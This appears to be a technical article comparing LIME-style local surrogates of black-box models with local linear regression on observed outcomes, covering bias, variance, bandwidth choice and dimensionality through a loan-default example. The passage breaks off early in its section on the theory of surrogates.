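# Local surrogates of a black-box model and local regression on observed data: when each is reliable

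## Two ways to fit a simple model near one case

A local approximation is a simple model, usually linear, that describes how an outcome depends on its inputs near a single case. Statisticians were fitting such models to data by the 1930s to follow curves whose overall shape they did not know. Since 2016, machine-learning researchers have also fitted them to the outputs of trained models that are too complicated to understand directly. The two groups use nearly the same arithmetic to answer different questions.

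Suppose a loan applicant already spends 30% of monthly income on debt. The lender feeds this ratio into a scoring model, along with other inputs such as income, age and the number of open accounts. The model returns a 17% probability of default, and the lender refuses the loan. The applicant may want to know how the model's prediction would change if the debt ratio were lower. A regulator, or the lender's own risk department, may want to know how actual default rates vary with the debt ratio among people like this applicant. The scoring model fully answers the applicant's question, because its output led to the refusal whether or not it was right, but it provides only indirect evidence on the regulator's question.

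An applicant has features x and an outcome y, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. The regression function m(x) is the true average outcome among people with features x, which here is their true probability of default. Each person's outcome differs from that average by noise, the part of y that the features do not determine, which has standard deviation σ. The noise is large for a yes-or-no outcome. At a true default probability of 17%, for example, σ is about 0.38. The data-generating process is the real mechanism that produces applicants, their features and their defaults. The black box f is the lender's trained model. Its developers built it to approximate m, and it may do so well for some values of x and badly for others.

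### One formula, two responses

"Near" needs a definition before anyone can fit anything. The neighbourhood of a case x₀ is the region that counts as near, and a number h, the bandwidth, sets its size. (The LIME literature calls it the kernel width.) A kernel K turns distance into weight: it is largest at x₀ and falls towards zero further out. Given points xᵢ, each with a response rᵢ, the local linear fit consists of the number a and the coefficients b that minimise

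Σᵢ K(‖xᵢ − x₀‖ / h) · (rᵢ − a − b·(xᵢ − x₀))²

The number a is the fitted value at the case. The vector b holds the local slopes, one per feature. A slope of 0.4 on the debt ratio means the response rises by about four percentage points when the ratio goes from 0.30 to 0.40.

A local surrogate uses the black box's outputs as responses, rᵢ = f(xᵢ), while direct local regression uses the observed outcomes, rᵢ = yᵢ. The rest of the formula can stay the same.

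Hastie and Loader (1993), in *Local Regression*, write the coefficients in closed form as (BᵀWB)⁻¹BᵀWr, where each row of B holds a 1 and the differences xᵢ − x₀, W has the kernel weights on its diagonal, and r is the vector of responses. The coefficients are linear in r, so if an analyst runs both methods on the same points with the same weights, the direct slope minus the surrogate slope equals the slope of a local fit to the differences yᵢ − f(xᵢ). Each difference is the black box's error at that point, m(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ), plus noise. These differences are the only reason the two methods can disagree when the points and weights are the same, but in practice the methods seldom use the same points.

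### The LIME procedure

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to work on any classifier or regression model, since it needs only the model's outputs. For the loan applicant it runs like this:

1. The software perturbs the applicant's features to create synthetic applicants, 5,000 of them by default.
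2. It submits each one to the black box and records the output. One such submission is a query.
3. It gives each synthetic applicant a weight that shrinks with distance from the real one, through an exponential kernel.
4. It fits a linear model to the outputs by weighted least squares, usually with a cap on the number of features.
5. The analyst reads the coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues put this more generally. From a family of readable models, LIME picks the model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g reproduces f under the proximity weights π, and Ω penalises complexity. g could also be a short decision tree. In their linear version, the Lasso (a regression that sets most coefficients to exactly zero) first selects K features, and least squares then fits their coefficients. Queries take little compute if the analyst has the model. In 2016 the whole procedure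 took under three seconds on a laptop for a forest of 1,000 trees.

These steps don't use the outcome y, and the LIME package's documentation lists the training labels as "not required". The package does need the training inputs, or summary statistics of them, to sample incomes and debt ratios from a plausible range.

The default settings for tabular data depart from the formula above. As *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes, the software first cuts every continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. To make a synthetic applicant, it picks one bin per feature at random and draws a value inside it. The surrogate's input for each feature is 1 if the synthetic applicant falls into the same bin as the real one and 0 if not, so its coefficients do not measure slopes in the original features. The weights also depend only on these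 zeros and ones. Two applicants who share all their bins therefore have the same explanation, up to sampling error.

A coefficient from this version compares the applicant's bin with the other three bins together, so its sign can differ from the sign of the slope. Suppose the black box's average predicted risk rises steadily over the four quartiles of the debt ratio, from 10% to 20%, 30% and 40%, and the other features simply add to it. An applicant in the third quartile gets a coefficient of 30 minus the average of 10, 20 and 40, or about +7 points. An applicant in the second quartile gets about −7 points, although the model's risk rises with debt everywhere. Both coefficients are correct as comparisons between bins, but a reader who takes them for slopes will get the sign wrong for the half of applicants in the lower two quartiles.

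If the analyst switches off binning, or uses one of the implementations that lack it, the coefficients are local slopes in the sense used here. With binning off, the package draws its synthetic points from a normal distribution centred on the mean of the training data, unless the analyst chooses to centre it on the applicant. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* calls this sampling from the data's centre of mass "problematic", but notes that widely spread points are more likely to include some on which the black box's answer changes. For an unusual applicant, most of the 5,000 queries then land far away, so only the kernel keeps the fit local, and there is no settled way to choose its width.

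### Local linear regression on observed outcomes

The direct method fits a model to records of real cases. *Robust Locally Weighted Regression and Smoothing Scatterplots* (Cleveland, 1979) gave the single-input version the form that most software still follows. The analyst chooses a fraction of the data, say half, and for each point of interest uses that fraction of the observations nearest to it. The tricube function, (1 − u³)³, sets each observation's weight, where u is its distance from the point divided by the distance to the edge of the neighbourhood. An observation halfway to the edge has a weight of 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way has 0.02. A weighted least-squares line through these observations gives the fitted value. Cleveland preferred a line to a weighted average because people tend to plot related variables, so the curve usually has a slope. The procedure also repeats the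 fit with less weight on observations far from the first curve, so that a few outliers cannot bend it.

Cleveland and Devlin (1988), in *Locally Weighted Regression*, extended the method to several inputs under the name loess. A year of age and a thousand dollars of income are not comparable, so they put features on a common scale by dividing each by its standard deviation before measuring distance. In one application, they fitted ozone levels around New York to solar radiation, temperature and wind speed. Each local fit used 40% of the 111 days of measurements, or about 44 days, weighted unequally. That was enough for a usable surface with three features, but a credit file has many more, and near neighbours quickly become scarce as the number of features grows.

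Fan and Gijbels (1992), in *Variable Bandwidth and Local Linear Regression Smoothers*, use a bandwidth h instead of a fixed share of the data. With a constant h, the fit near a case in a sparse region uses few observations, so they let the bandwidth vary from one observation to another to allow more smoothing there. One of their simulations has a yes-or-no response, like loan default, with 400 observations and a single input.

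Most of this work focuses on the fitted value a. Hastie and Loader describe the slope of the local line as a by-product that estimates the derivative of the regression function. Ruppert and Wand's *Multivariate Locally Weighted Least Squares Regression* (1994) works out the large-sample behaviour of such fits with several features. For the loan applicant, the analyst would take past borrowers, scale their features, weight each borrower by nearness to the applicant, regress their actual defaults on the features, and read the coefficient on the debt ratio.

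### Three possible designs

A local fit depends on where its points lie and which response is paired with each. The points may be synthetic or observed, and the response may be the black-box model's output or an observed outcome. Only three of the four combinations are possible, because synthetic points have no observed outcomes.

| Points | Response | Supply of points near the case | What the slope estimates |
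|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Black-box output f(x) | As many as the analyst can query | The slope of f, including at inputs no real person has |
| Observed | Black-box output f(x) | The records that happen to lie there | The slope of f where real people are |
| Observed | Observed outcome y | The records that happen to lie there | The slope of m, blurred by noise |

Observed outcomes at synthetic points do not exist. An analyst can invent an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.31 and otherwise the same features as the real one, and the black box will return a score for that invention within a millisecond. Nobody ever lent this person money, so there is no repayment record to look up. The whole data shortage of direct local regression comes from this. (A lender's records are thinner still, as they show repayment only for the loans it granted.)

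LIME draws each feature separately and ignores the correlations between them, so some synthetic applicants may be 22 years old with 30 years of employment. The black box still returns predictions for these applicants, and those predictions affect the surrogate's slope even though the training data contained no similar cases.

Fitting the surrogate to black-box outputs at observed points avoids invented cases, but limits the number of points to those in the data. Gruber and Kopper, in *Introduction to Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, do this in their opening illustration, where they leave the data unperturbed, weight the points by nearness to one case, and fit a linear boundary. They then argue for perturbation in practice, because the original data do not cover the feature space well enough and a surrogate needs more anchor points in sparse areas. Their illustration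 cannot show how the two methods differ, because their black box separates the two classes perfectly on the points they use. Its predicted classes are therefore the observed classes, and a surrogate fitted to them is identical to a direct regression. Any model that has memorised its training records will produce this false agreement, so a comparison at observed points needs records that the black box did not train on.

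### True to the model, true to the data

Researchers who study explanations have their own names for the split between the applicant's question and the regulator's, and Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use them in the title *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They discuss a dispute over Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides a model's prediction for one case among the features. One version breaks the correlations between features and credits only features that the model uses. Another keeps the correlations, so a feature that the model ignores can get credit because it is correlated with one that the model uses. Chen and colleagues argue that neither version is right in general and that the choice depends on the purpose.

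Their credit example uses a model that predicts default, trained on loans from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub. They reset applicants' features to the average in the order each version ranked them, and the predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the ranking from the version that breaks correlations. Their biology example uses gene-expression data from leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. In that example, the version that keeps correlations found more of the 40.

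The slogan describes the choice between local surrogates and local regression well, but the experiments match that choice only in part. Both versions explain a fitted model, and neither regresses outcomes on features near a case. "The data" in the title means the correlations among the inputs. Chen and colleagues also improved the gene ranking while keeping the version that breaks correlations, by replacing the Lasso with a regression that spreads weight over correlated genes. The problem in the biology example therefore came partly from the model, and changing the explanation method was only one way around it. Direct local regression is true to the data in a stronger sense, because it is fitted to the observed outcomes rather than to a black box's predictions.

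Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) formalize this distinction in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*. A statistic of a dataset is a few numbers computed from a table of observations. A statistic of a function is a few numbers computed from a function, a probability distribution over inputs and possibly one case. They list LIME among the statistics of functions. The slope from a direct local regression is a statistic of a dataset, like any other regression coefficient.

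Their definition includes a probability distribution, which is easy to overlook. Because of it, LIME at synthetic points and LIME at observed points are different statistics of the same f, and changing the sampling scheme can change the answer even when the model stays the same. Bordt and colleagues mainly complain that papers rarely specify what question such a statistic answers. Feature-attribution methods are all meant to show which features are "important" to a prediction, yet they often disagree, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. A slope has a clearer meaning, provided that the analyst names the function, the neighbourhood and the weights.

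### Fidelity is not truth

Fidelity is how closely a surrogate reproduces the black box's outputs. Ribeiro and colleagues require the explanation to match how the black box behaves near the case. The LIME package reports this local fidelity as an R², the share of the weighted variation in the black box's outputs that the surrogate accounts for. A low R² is a useful sign that f bends too sharply for a linear fit. R² doesn't measure whether f is correct, because its calculation doesn't use observed outcomes.

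Two straight lines are enough to show it. Let x be the debt ratio, and suppose that

- the true probability of default is m(x) = 0.05 + 0.4x;
- the black box computes f(x) = 0.23 − 0.2x.

At the applicant's ratio of 0.3, the black box's prediction matches the true risk of 17%. Its error is at most six percentage points for ratios between 0.2 and 0.4. A linear surrogate recovers the black box's slope of −0.2 exactly, at any bandwidth, with an R² of 1. The applicant can correctly conclude from this slope that more debt would have improved the score, perverse as that is, but the slope has the wrong sign for the regulator, who is interested in how the true risk changes with debt.

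A large part of LIME's purpose is to explain bad models faithfully. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. A reader could see at once that it would not generalize to other text. That judgement came from the reader's knowledge of the subject, since the surrogate only described, correctly, what the classifier did.

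A direct regression on the same posts would not have helped, because the association was in the data. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. Garreau and von Luxburg retell a similar medical case, in which a model trained on hospital data predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma, probably because hospitals treated asthmatic patients fastest. A local regression on the observed deaths would tend to find the same negative slope, which would correctly describe those hospitals' patients. The slope of m compares different people drawn from the data-generating process. Whether this applicant would become a safer borrower by paying off a debt is a causal question, and neither kind of local fit can answer it without further assumptions.

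## Theory of direct local regression: noise, sparsity and bandwidth

A slope fitted to past borrowers' defaults estimates the slope of m at the case, which is what the regulator wants to know. Noise in the outcomes makes the estimate vary from one sample of borrowers to the next, and curvature in m tilts the fitted line away from the tangent at the case. A wider neighbourhood reduces the error from noise but increases the error from curvature.

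### Bias and variance of a local slope

Start with one feature and a kernel that gives equal weight to the N borrowers within a distance h of the case and none to the rest. The least-squares slope is

b = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄) yᵢ / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̄ is the average of the feature inside the window. Each outcome carries noise with variance σ², so the variance of b is σ² / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)². If the borrowers lie evenly across the window, their mean squared distance from its centre is h²/3, and the variance comes to 3σ²/(N h²). A kernel that tapers off has another constant in place of the 3, and N gives way to the effective number of observations, n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ² for weights wᵢ. Up to that constant, the variance of a local slope is σ²/(n_eff h²).

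The fitted value a has variance σ²/n_eff, without the h² that appears in the denominator of the slope's variance. The slope is harder to estimate because noise can tilt a line much more when the points are close together. Halving h also halves n_eff, since the narrower window holds fewer points, so the variance of the fitted value doubles while the variance of the slope increases by a factor of eight.

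The bias comes from the terms that a straight line leaves out. At a distance u from the case, m equals m(x₀) + m′u + m″u²/2 + m‴u³/6 plus smaller terms. In a symmetric window, the squared term has the same effect on both sides, so it shifts the fitted value by m″h²/6 but does not change the slope. The cubic term adds m‴h²/10 to the slope. At the edge of the data, where all the neighbours are on one side, the squared term also changes the slope, by about m″h/2. For small h, this is much larger than the slope bias in a symmetric window.

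Suppose that 6,000 past loans have debt ratios evenly distributed between 0 and 0.6, that σ is 0.38 throughout, and that the true risk at a ratio of 0.3 + u is 0.17 + 0.4u + 0.6u² + u³. The correct slope at 0.3 is 0.4. The formulas above give these errors:

| h | Loans in the window | Bias of slope | Standard error of slope | Total error of slope (root mean square) | Total error of fitted value (percentage points) |
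|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.416 | 0.416 | 1.2 |
| 0.135 | 2,700 | 0.011 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.8 |
| 0.24 | 4,800 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.053 | 1.3 |
| 0.30 | 6,000 | 0.054 | 0.028 | 0.061 | 1.9 |

The fitted value is most accurate at h = 0.135, and the slope is most accurate at h = 0.24. An analyst who tunes the window for prediction and then uses the slope from that fit gets a slope error about 80% larger than at h = 0.24. With 1,000 loans in the narrowest window, the predicted risk is accurate to about one percentage point, but the standard error of the slope is larger than the slope.

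Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments*, find the same orders of magnitude when estimating how fast an average outcome changes with the dose of a treatment. Their estimator has a bias of order h² and a variance of order 1/(nh³), so the best h shrinks as n^(−1/7). Standard selectors for the regression function produce an h that shrinks faster, as n^(−1/5). With d features, n_eff is proportional to n·h^d and the two exponents become −1/(d + 6) and −1/(d + 4). For this case, Lu (1996) extended the large-sample results of Ruppert and Wand from the fitted value to the slopes. The two rates differ only if m has a third derivative, because with only two the slope's bias is of order h and both bandwidths shrink at the same rate.

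### Choosing h with held-out outcomes

The analyst does not know m″ or m‴, so the formulas cannot supply h. Cross-validation can. For each candidate h, the analyst predicts every borrower's outcome from a local fit that leaves that borrower out, and averages the squared errors:

CV(h) = (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − a₋ᵢ(xᵢ))²

The expected value of this average is σ² plus the mean squared gap between the fit and m. Since σ² is the same for every h, the h with the lowest score estimates the best h for prediction. We can compute the score without knowing m because each new outcome is an unbiased but noisy measurement of m.

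Henderson, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient-based smoothing parameter selection for nonparametric regression estimation*, call bandwidth choice for gradients difficult because the gradient is not observed directly. In large samples, their procedure yields bandwidths that behave as if the analyst had known the true gradient. Many analysts still choose the bandwidth by prediction error, and the evidence on how much this harms derivative estimates is mixed. *Naive Penalized Spline Estimators of Derivatives Achieve Optimal Rates of Convergence* (2022) concludes that a local polynomial tuned for the regression function reaches the optimal rate only for derivatives of even order, which excludes the slope (the first derivative). In simulations where each input was a whole curve, *Scalar-on-function local linear regression and beyond* (2019) found that the cross-validated bandwidth failed "drastically"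 for the derivative, most of all in larger samples, while a bootstrap method built for the derivative worked well. *Local Polynomial Regression Based on Functional Data* (2011), however, found that cross-validation generally gave satisfactory derivative estimates with repeated curves and correlated errors.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because in the one-feature case above the ratio of the two best bandwidths grows only as n^(2/35). A hundredfold increase in data raises that ratio by about 30%. Its starting value depends on the shape of m, so simulations from a single study are not enough to determine it in general. The direction of the error is more predictable, since cross-validation tends to choose a window too narrow for estimating the slope, which makes the estimate more noisy than biased.

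Zhang and Chen recommend an h of order n^(−1/5) for confidence intervals, even though it does not give the most accurate estimate, because the usual interval accounts for noise but ignores bias. In the loan example, a nominal 95% interval would contain the true slope about 95% of the time at h = 0.135. At h = 0.24, where bias and standard error are nearly equal, it would do so only about 86% of the time, although the slope estimate is more accurate.

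A second difficulty is that CV(h) averages over all borrowers, while the analyst cares about one. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, points out that there is no reliable proxy for the error at a single point. Ausset, Clémençon and Portier (2020), in *Nearest Neighbour Based Estimates of Gradients*, compromise by running the leave-one-out procedure only on cases near the point of interest. This makes the choice local but bases it on fewer outcomes, and the procedure still evaluates predictions instead of slopes.

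### How quickly neighbours run out

With one feature, 6,000 loans were enough for a usable slope, but they quickly become too few as features are added. If d features are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, a cube that holds a fraction r of the data has edges of length r^(1/d). A cube with 1% of the data therefore spans 1% of the axis in one dimension, 63% of each axis in ten dimensions and 91% in fifty. Bourel (2019), in *Curse of dimensionality*, adds that a cube with 10% of the data spans 80% of each axis in ten dimensions, and that such neighbourhoods are "no longer 'local'". With ten features, the 1% of records nearest to a borrower include people with almost any debt ratio.

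If the window size is fixed, the number of rows needed also grows rapidly with dimension. To get 30 observations in a window that covers a fifth of each axis, an analyst needs 750 rows in two dimensions, about 94,000 in five and about 290 million in ten.

Thirty observations would be far too few for loan defaults. With σ = 0.38 and h = 0.1, the standard error of the slope would be about 1.2, three times the true slope of 0.4 in the earlier example. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 4,300 observations inside the window. In ten dimensions, that would require a dataset of about 42 billion rows, more than any lender has.

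The software reflects these limits. The loess function in the statistics language R accepts at most four features. *Local Linear Forests* (Friedberg, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2019) left classical local linear regression out of its main comparison because loess and the locfit package failed beyond six features.

The arithmetic assumes that features are uniform and independent, which is close to the worst case, and real features are correlated. It also assumes that a useful neighbourhood must be narrow along every axis. Most ways around the problem drop one of these assumptions.

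### Stone's bound

A better smoother cannot escape the problem if nothing more is known about m than its smoothness. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, considers all regression functions of d features that are p times differentiable. He shows that, under regularity conditions, the best achievable squared error shrinks as

n^(−2p/(2p + d))

and that for a first derivative, such as a slope, it shrinks as n^(−2(p − 1)/(2p + d)). He had derived the same exponents two years earlier, in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Estimators*. The rates are minimax: some estimator attains them on every function in the class, and no estimator does better on the hardest ones.

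For p = 2, the usual assumption for local linear fits, the exponents convert into the amount of data needed for a fixed improvement:

| Features (d) | Data needed to halve the squared error of the fitted value | Data needed to halve the squared error of the slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 times as much | 5.7 times |
| 10 | 11 times | 128 times |
| 50 | about 12,000 times | about 130 million times |

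Greater smoothness improves the convergence rate. If m had ten derivatives and ten features, the exponent for the fitted value would be 20/30, not far from its value with one feature and p = 2. But a local linear fit can use only the first few derivatives. Higher-order polynomials can use more, but in ten dimensions they have too many coefficients to estimate.

The bound applies to every method that learns from the same n outcomes, including the black box, so a surrogate cannot avoid it by querying the black box more often.

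Stone's rates describe large samples and leave out the constants. Ausset and colleagues give a bound for a finite sample. They take the k nearest neighbours of a case, fit a local linear model with a Lasso penalty, and show that with high probability the error of the whole vector of slopes is at most a constant times

√s · (σ√(log(D/δ)/k) / τ + L·τ)

Here D is the number of features, s is the number with a non-zero slope at the case, δ is the allowed probability of failure, τ bounds the distance to the kth neighbour, and L measures the curvature of m. The expression omits some numerical factors inside the logarithm and the root. The first term is the noise, which has the familiar form σ/(√n_eff · h), and the second is the bias. The leading constant is 576, so the bound is too loose to use as an error bar, but it shows which quantities matter.

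A penalty on the slopes reduces the noise but does not bring the neighbours any closer. If only three of fifty features have a slope at the case, s is 3 and the other features enter the noise term only through a logarithm. But all fifty still determine which observations count as neighbours, so τ is as large as in any fifty-dimensional problem. Balancing the two terms gives an error of order n^(−1/(4 + D)), which is Stone's rate for a slope with p = 2 and all D features.

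### Structure that softens the bound

Stone's class includes very complicated functions, and real regression functions may be simpler. For example, m may depend on only a few features. *Minimax-optimal nonparametric regression in high dimensions* (2014) studies the case where the number of relevant features grows no faster than the logarithm of n, while the number of candidate features may be much larger than n. The difficulty of the regression then depends mainly on the relevant features, with some added difficulty from having to find them. If an analyst knew that only the debt ratio and income mattered, the number of rows required would fall from 290 million to 750.

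Another possibility is that the features act separately, so that m(x) = m₁(x₁) + … + m_d(x_d), where each part is a function of one feature. Stone proved in 1985 that suitable spline estimates of such an additive function achieve the one-feature rate, n^(−2p/(2p + 1)), whatever d is, as Braun, Kohler and Krzyżak (2019) recount in *Analysis of the rate of convergence of neural network regression estimates*. If the parts involve up to d* features each, the rate is the one for d* features. Yuan and Zhou (2015) combine additivity with sparsity in *Minimax Optimal Rates of Estimation in High Dimensional Additive Models*. Under both assumptions, the rate is either that of high-dimensional linear regression or that of a single-feature curve, depending on smoothness and dimension.

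If m is additive, its derivative with respect to the debt ratio depends only on the debt ratio, so it is the same for a young borrower with two accounts as for an old one with ten. The analyst can keep the window narrow in the debt ratio and use borrowers of every age and income, after modelling those features separately. An ordinary kernel in all d features discards borrowers whose age or income is far from the target's. The faster convergence rates require an estimator that assumes additivity, so local linear regression with a round neighbourhood does not achieve them even when m is additive.

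If the additivity assumption is wrong, the estimate has a bias that no bandwidth removes. For example, if the debt ratio matters more for people with low incomes, an additive fit still gives the same average slope at every income, however small the bandwidth.

Some flexible black boxes can exploit such structure. Braun and colleagues review proofs that neural networks reach the d*-feature rate when m is a composition of functions that each take at most d* inputs. These proofs mostly concern the network with the lowest possible training error, which ordinary training does not reliably find. When m is a sum of functions of a few linear combinations of the features, Braun and colleagues prove a one-feature rate for a network that an analyst can compute.

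### Data near a low-dimensional surface

The data may also have fewer dimensions than features. Kpotufe measures local dimension by how quickly the share of the data inside a ball around a point grows with the ball's radius. If doubling the radius multiplies that share by about 2^d, the data have local dimension d there, even if they have D features. Examples include data on a d-dimensional plane or gently curved surface, and records with at most d non-zero entries. The local dimension can differ from place to place.

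A weighted average of the k nearest neighbours has a variance of order 1/k and a squared bias of order r², where r is the distance to the kth neighbour. With local dimension d, r is about (k/n)^(1/d). Balancing the two gives a squared error of order n^(−2/(2 + d)), which is Stone's rate for p = 1 with the local dimension in place of the number of columns. Kpotufe also proves that no method can do better in general. The analyst need not know d, because neighbours are closer when d is low. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) makes the same point about data that need not form a smooth surface. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves that the guarantee can hold at every point of a smooth surface at once.

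Kpotufe's rule chooses k using a guess at the noise and the distances from the case to its neighbours. The analyst increases k until the guess divided by k no longer exceeds the squared distance to the kth neighbour. This makes k large in dense regions. The rule avoids having to estimate the error at a single point.

When data with ten features lie near a three-dimensional surface, halving the radius removes seven eighths of the neighbours, compared with 99.9% if the data were spread uniformly over all ten dimensions. This may be why local methods often predict better on real data than calculations for uniform data imply.

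These results are about predictions and do not carry over to slopes. Suppose a credit file lists income, monthly debt payments and the debt ratio, which is payments divided by income. The records then lie on a two-dimensional surface in three dimensions, which makes neighbours easier to find. But no two borrowers with the same income and payments have different debt ratios, so the data cannot be used to estimate the slope in that direction. A local regression on all three features will return an arbitrary number or one that depends on the penalty. Near-collinear features cause a milder form of this problem, because the spread of the data perpendicular to the surface replaces h in the variance formula and may be tiny. Ausset and colleagues rule the problem out by assuming that the data have positive density in every direction around the case. The analyst can still estimate how risk changes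 along the surface, for instance when payments rise and the debt ratio rises with them.

### Neighbourhoods that a forest learns

When only a few features matter but nobody knows which, the outcomes can help find the neighbours. A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. A tree splits the borrowers on one feature at a time, choosing splits that separate high outcomes from low ones, until each final group, or leaf, is small. The prediction for an applicant is usually the average outcome in the applicant's leaf in each tree, averaged over all the trees.

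The same prediction is a weighted average of all past outcomes. In each tree, the borrowers in the applicant's leaf share a weight of 1 equally, and everyone else gets 0. A borrower's weight in the forest, αᵢ, is their average weight across the trees. If a two-tree forest puts the applicant in leaves of five and ten borrowers, a borrower in both leaves has a weight of (1/5 + 1/10)/2 = 0.15, and one in only the larger leaf has a weight of 0.05. *Generalized Random Forests* (2016) uses such weights in place of a kernel for a wide range of estimation problems, and the explanation method MAPLE also uses them.

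The trees split mostly on features that predict the outcome, so the neighbourhood is narrow in those features and wide in the rest. Irrelevant features therefore no longer keep the neighbours far away, as they still did with the Lasso.

*Local Linear Forests* adds a regression. Friedberg and colleagues choose the level a and slopes b that minimise

Σᵢ αᵢ (yᵢ − a − b·(xᵢ − x₀))² + λ‖b‖²

Friedberg and colleagues combine a local linear fit, weighted by the forest, with a ridge penalty that shrinks the slopes towards zero and keeps them stable when the neighbourhood holds few points. The forest alone approximates a smooth trend by steps, and the linear term corrects this. When growing the trees, they also fit a ridge regression within each group before splitting it, and split on the residuals, so that the trees do not split on trends the final regression will capture.

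Their theorem covers the fitted value at a fixed point. It assumes that m has two continuous derivatives and that each tree is "honest", meaning that the outcomes used to choose its splits are separate from those used to estimate within its leaves. The error is then approximately normal in large samples, which justifies a confidence interval. The guaranteed rate is very slow, however. With five features and the most favourable constants the theorem allows, the guaranteed variance shrinks no faster than n^(−0.04), compared with n^(−0.03) for an ordinary forest and Stone's n^(−0.44) for the squared error. A thousandfold increase in data would therefore cut the guaranteed variance by a quarter.

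In simulations, forests learn much faster than this. One design, a standard test function due to Jerome Friedman, has outcomes

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

with uniform features and σ = 5. Friedberg and colleagues averaged 50 runs. With only the five relevant features and 500 observations, the root mean squared error was 2.36 for an ordinary honest forest and 2.03 for the local linear one. With 10,000 observations the errors were 1.32 and 1.18. The squared error of the local linear forest thus fell roughly as n^(−0.36), far closer to Stone's exponent than to the guarantee.

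Adding 15 irrelevant features made the correction more valuable. At 500 observations, the reported errors are 8.82 without it and 4.85 with it. The first exceeds the standard deviation of the true function, about 4.9, so the figures are probably mislabelled squared errors. Their square roots, 3.0 and 2.2, fit the other results. Across this design and two others, the local linear forest had the lower error in 17 of 18 settings. The exception was a smooth trend in one of five features with 10,000 observations, where its error was 0.42 against 0.28.

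The confidence intervals did worse, especially on Friedman's function, where nominal 95% intervals from the local linear forest contained the true value between 59% and 75% of the time, and those from the ordinary forest between 45% and 70%. Coverage was much better on the other two designs, at 89% or more for the local linear forest. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that the samples were too small for the large-sample theory to apply. An analyst with one real dataset cannot tell which of these situations they are in.

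Applicants at the edge of the data are also a problem. In *Using Forests in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs*, Liu and Qi (2024) tested forests at cutoffs, where all the usable neighbours are on one side. They found that forests can be biased there in finite samples, though the linear correction helps when the trend is strongly linear.

### What remains unsolved for slopes

None of this evidence concerns b, which is the larger gap for the regulator's question. Friedberg and colleagues use the slopes to improve predictions and say that they have not explored them as estimates. The slopes call for caution because the ridge penalty shrinks them. With a single feature, it multiplies the unpenalised slope by v/(v + λ), where v is the weighted variance of the feature in the neighbourhood, so a λ equal to v halves the slope. Cross-validation may not prevent this, because it sets λ to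 predict outcomes well, and a prediction at the centre of a balanced neighbourhood hardly depends on the slope. *Forest Guided Smoothing* (2021) offers a form that is easier to analyse. It fits an elliptical kernel to the forest's weights and runs an ordinary local linear regression with that kernel, so the slopes carry no ridge penalty, although the bandwidth still has to be suitable for estimating them.

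Forests also stop helping when every feature matters, because the trees have no irrelevant feature along which to widen the neighbourhood. A tree that divides 10,000 borrowers into leaves of five halves the data about eleven times on the way to each leaf. If two features matter, each gets five or six of those cuts, and the leaf spans around 2% of each axis. If ten matter equally, each gets about one cut, and the leaf spans about half of each axis, as would a cube containing the same number of borrowers. If fifty matter, the path to a typical leaf never splits on most of them.

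In that situation, no known method estimates a truly local slope precisely from a few thousand noisy outcomes, and Stone's bound rules one out unless m has further structure. An analyst can assume such structure and check its predictions on held-out outcomes. That check is weak for slopes, because two models whose predictive accuracy differs by less than the noise can still differ in how risk changes with debt.

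## Theory of local surrogates: free queries and an unsettled neighbourhood

To fit a local surrogate, the analyst can query the black box at as many invented inputs as needed, so there is no shortage of neighbours as features are added. If the model is deterministic, the responses also contain no noise, because repeating a query gives the same prediction.

Suppose f is linear near an applicant with ten features. The local fit then has 11 unknowns: the level a and ten slopes. The analyst queries the applicant and ten copies, each with one feature changed by a small step t, and computes

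bⱼ = (f(x₀ + t·eⱼ) − f(x₀)) / t

where eⱼ is a change of one unit in feature j alone. These 11 queries give all ten slopes exactly, and with fifty features it would take 51. A direct regression on ten features needed about 42 billion records to get the standard error of a slope down to 0.1.

The step t still matters in practice. If the lender rounds its predictions to whole percentage points, each one can be off by half a point, and a slope computed from a one-point change in the debt ratio can be off by as much as 1. The problem is deeper for models built from decision trees, because their predictions are constant between splits. The slope is therefore zero at almost every point, and any nonzero estimate depends on how far apart the queries are.

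### What more queries cannot remove

When f curves, the surrogate's slope has two sources of error. Sampling error arises because random queries land in different places on each run. Misfit is the difference between the slope of the line that best fits f within the window and the slope of f at the case being explained.

If the lender's model is perfect, f equals the true risk in the earlier example, 0.17 + 0.4u + 0.6u² + u³ at a debt ratio of 0.3 + u. In a window of h = 0.1, the slope from 5,000 random queries has a standard error of about 0.0006, compared with 0.093 for the slope from 5,000 actual loans. The misfit is 0.006 for both. A million queries would reduce the surrogate's standard error to 0.00004 but leave the misfit unchanged.

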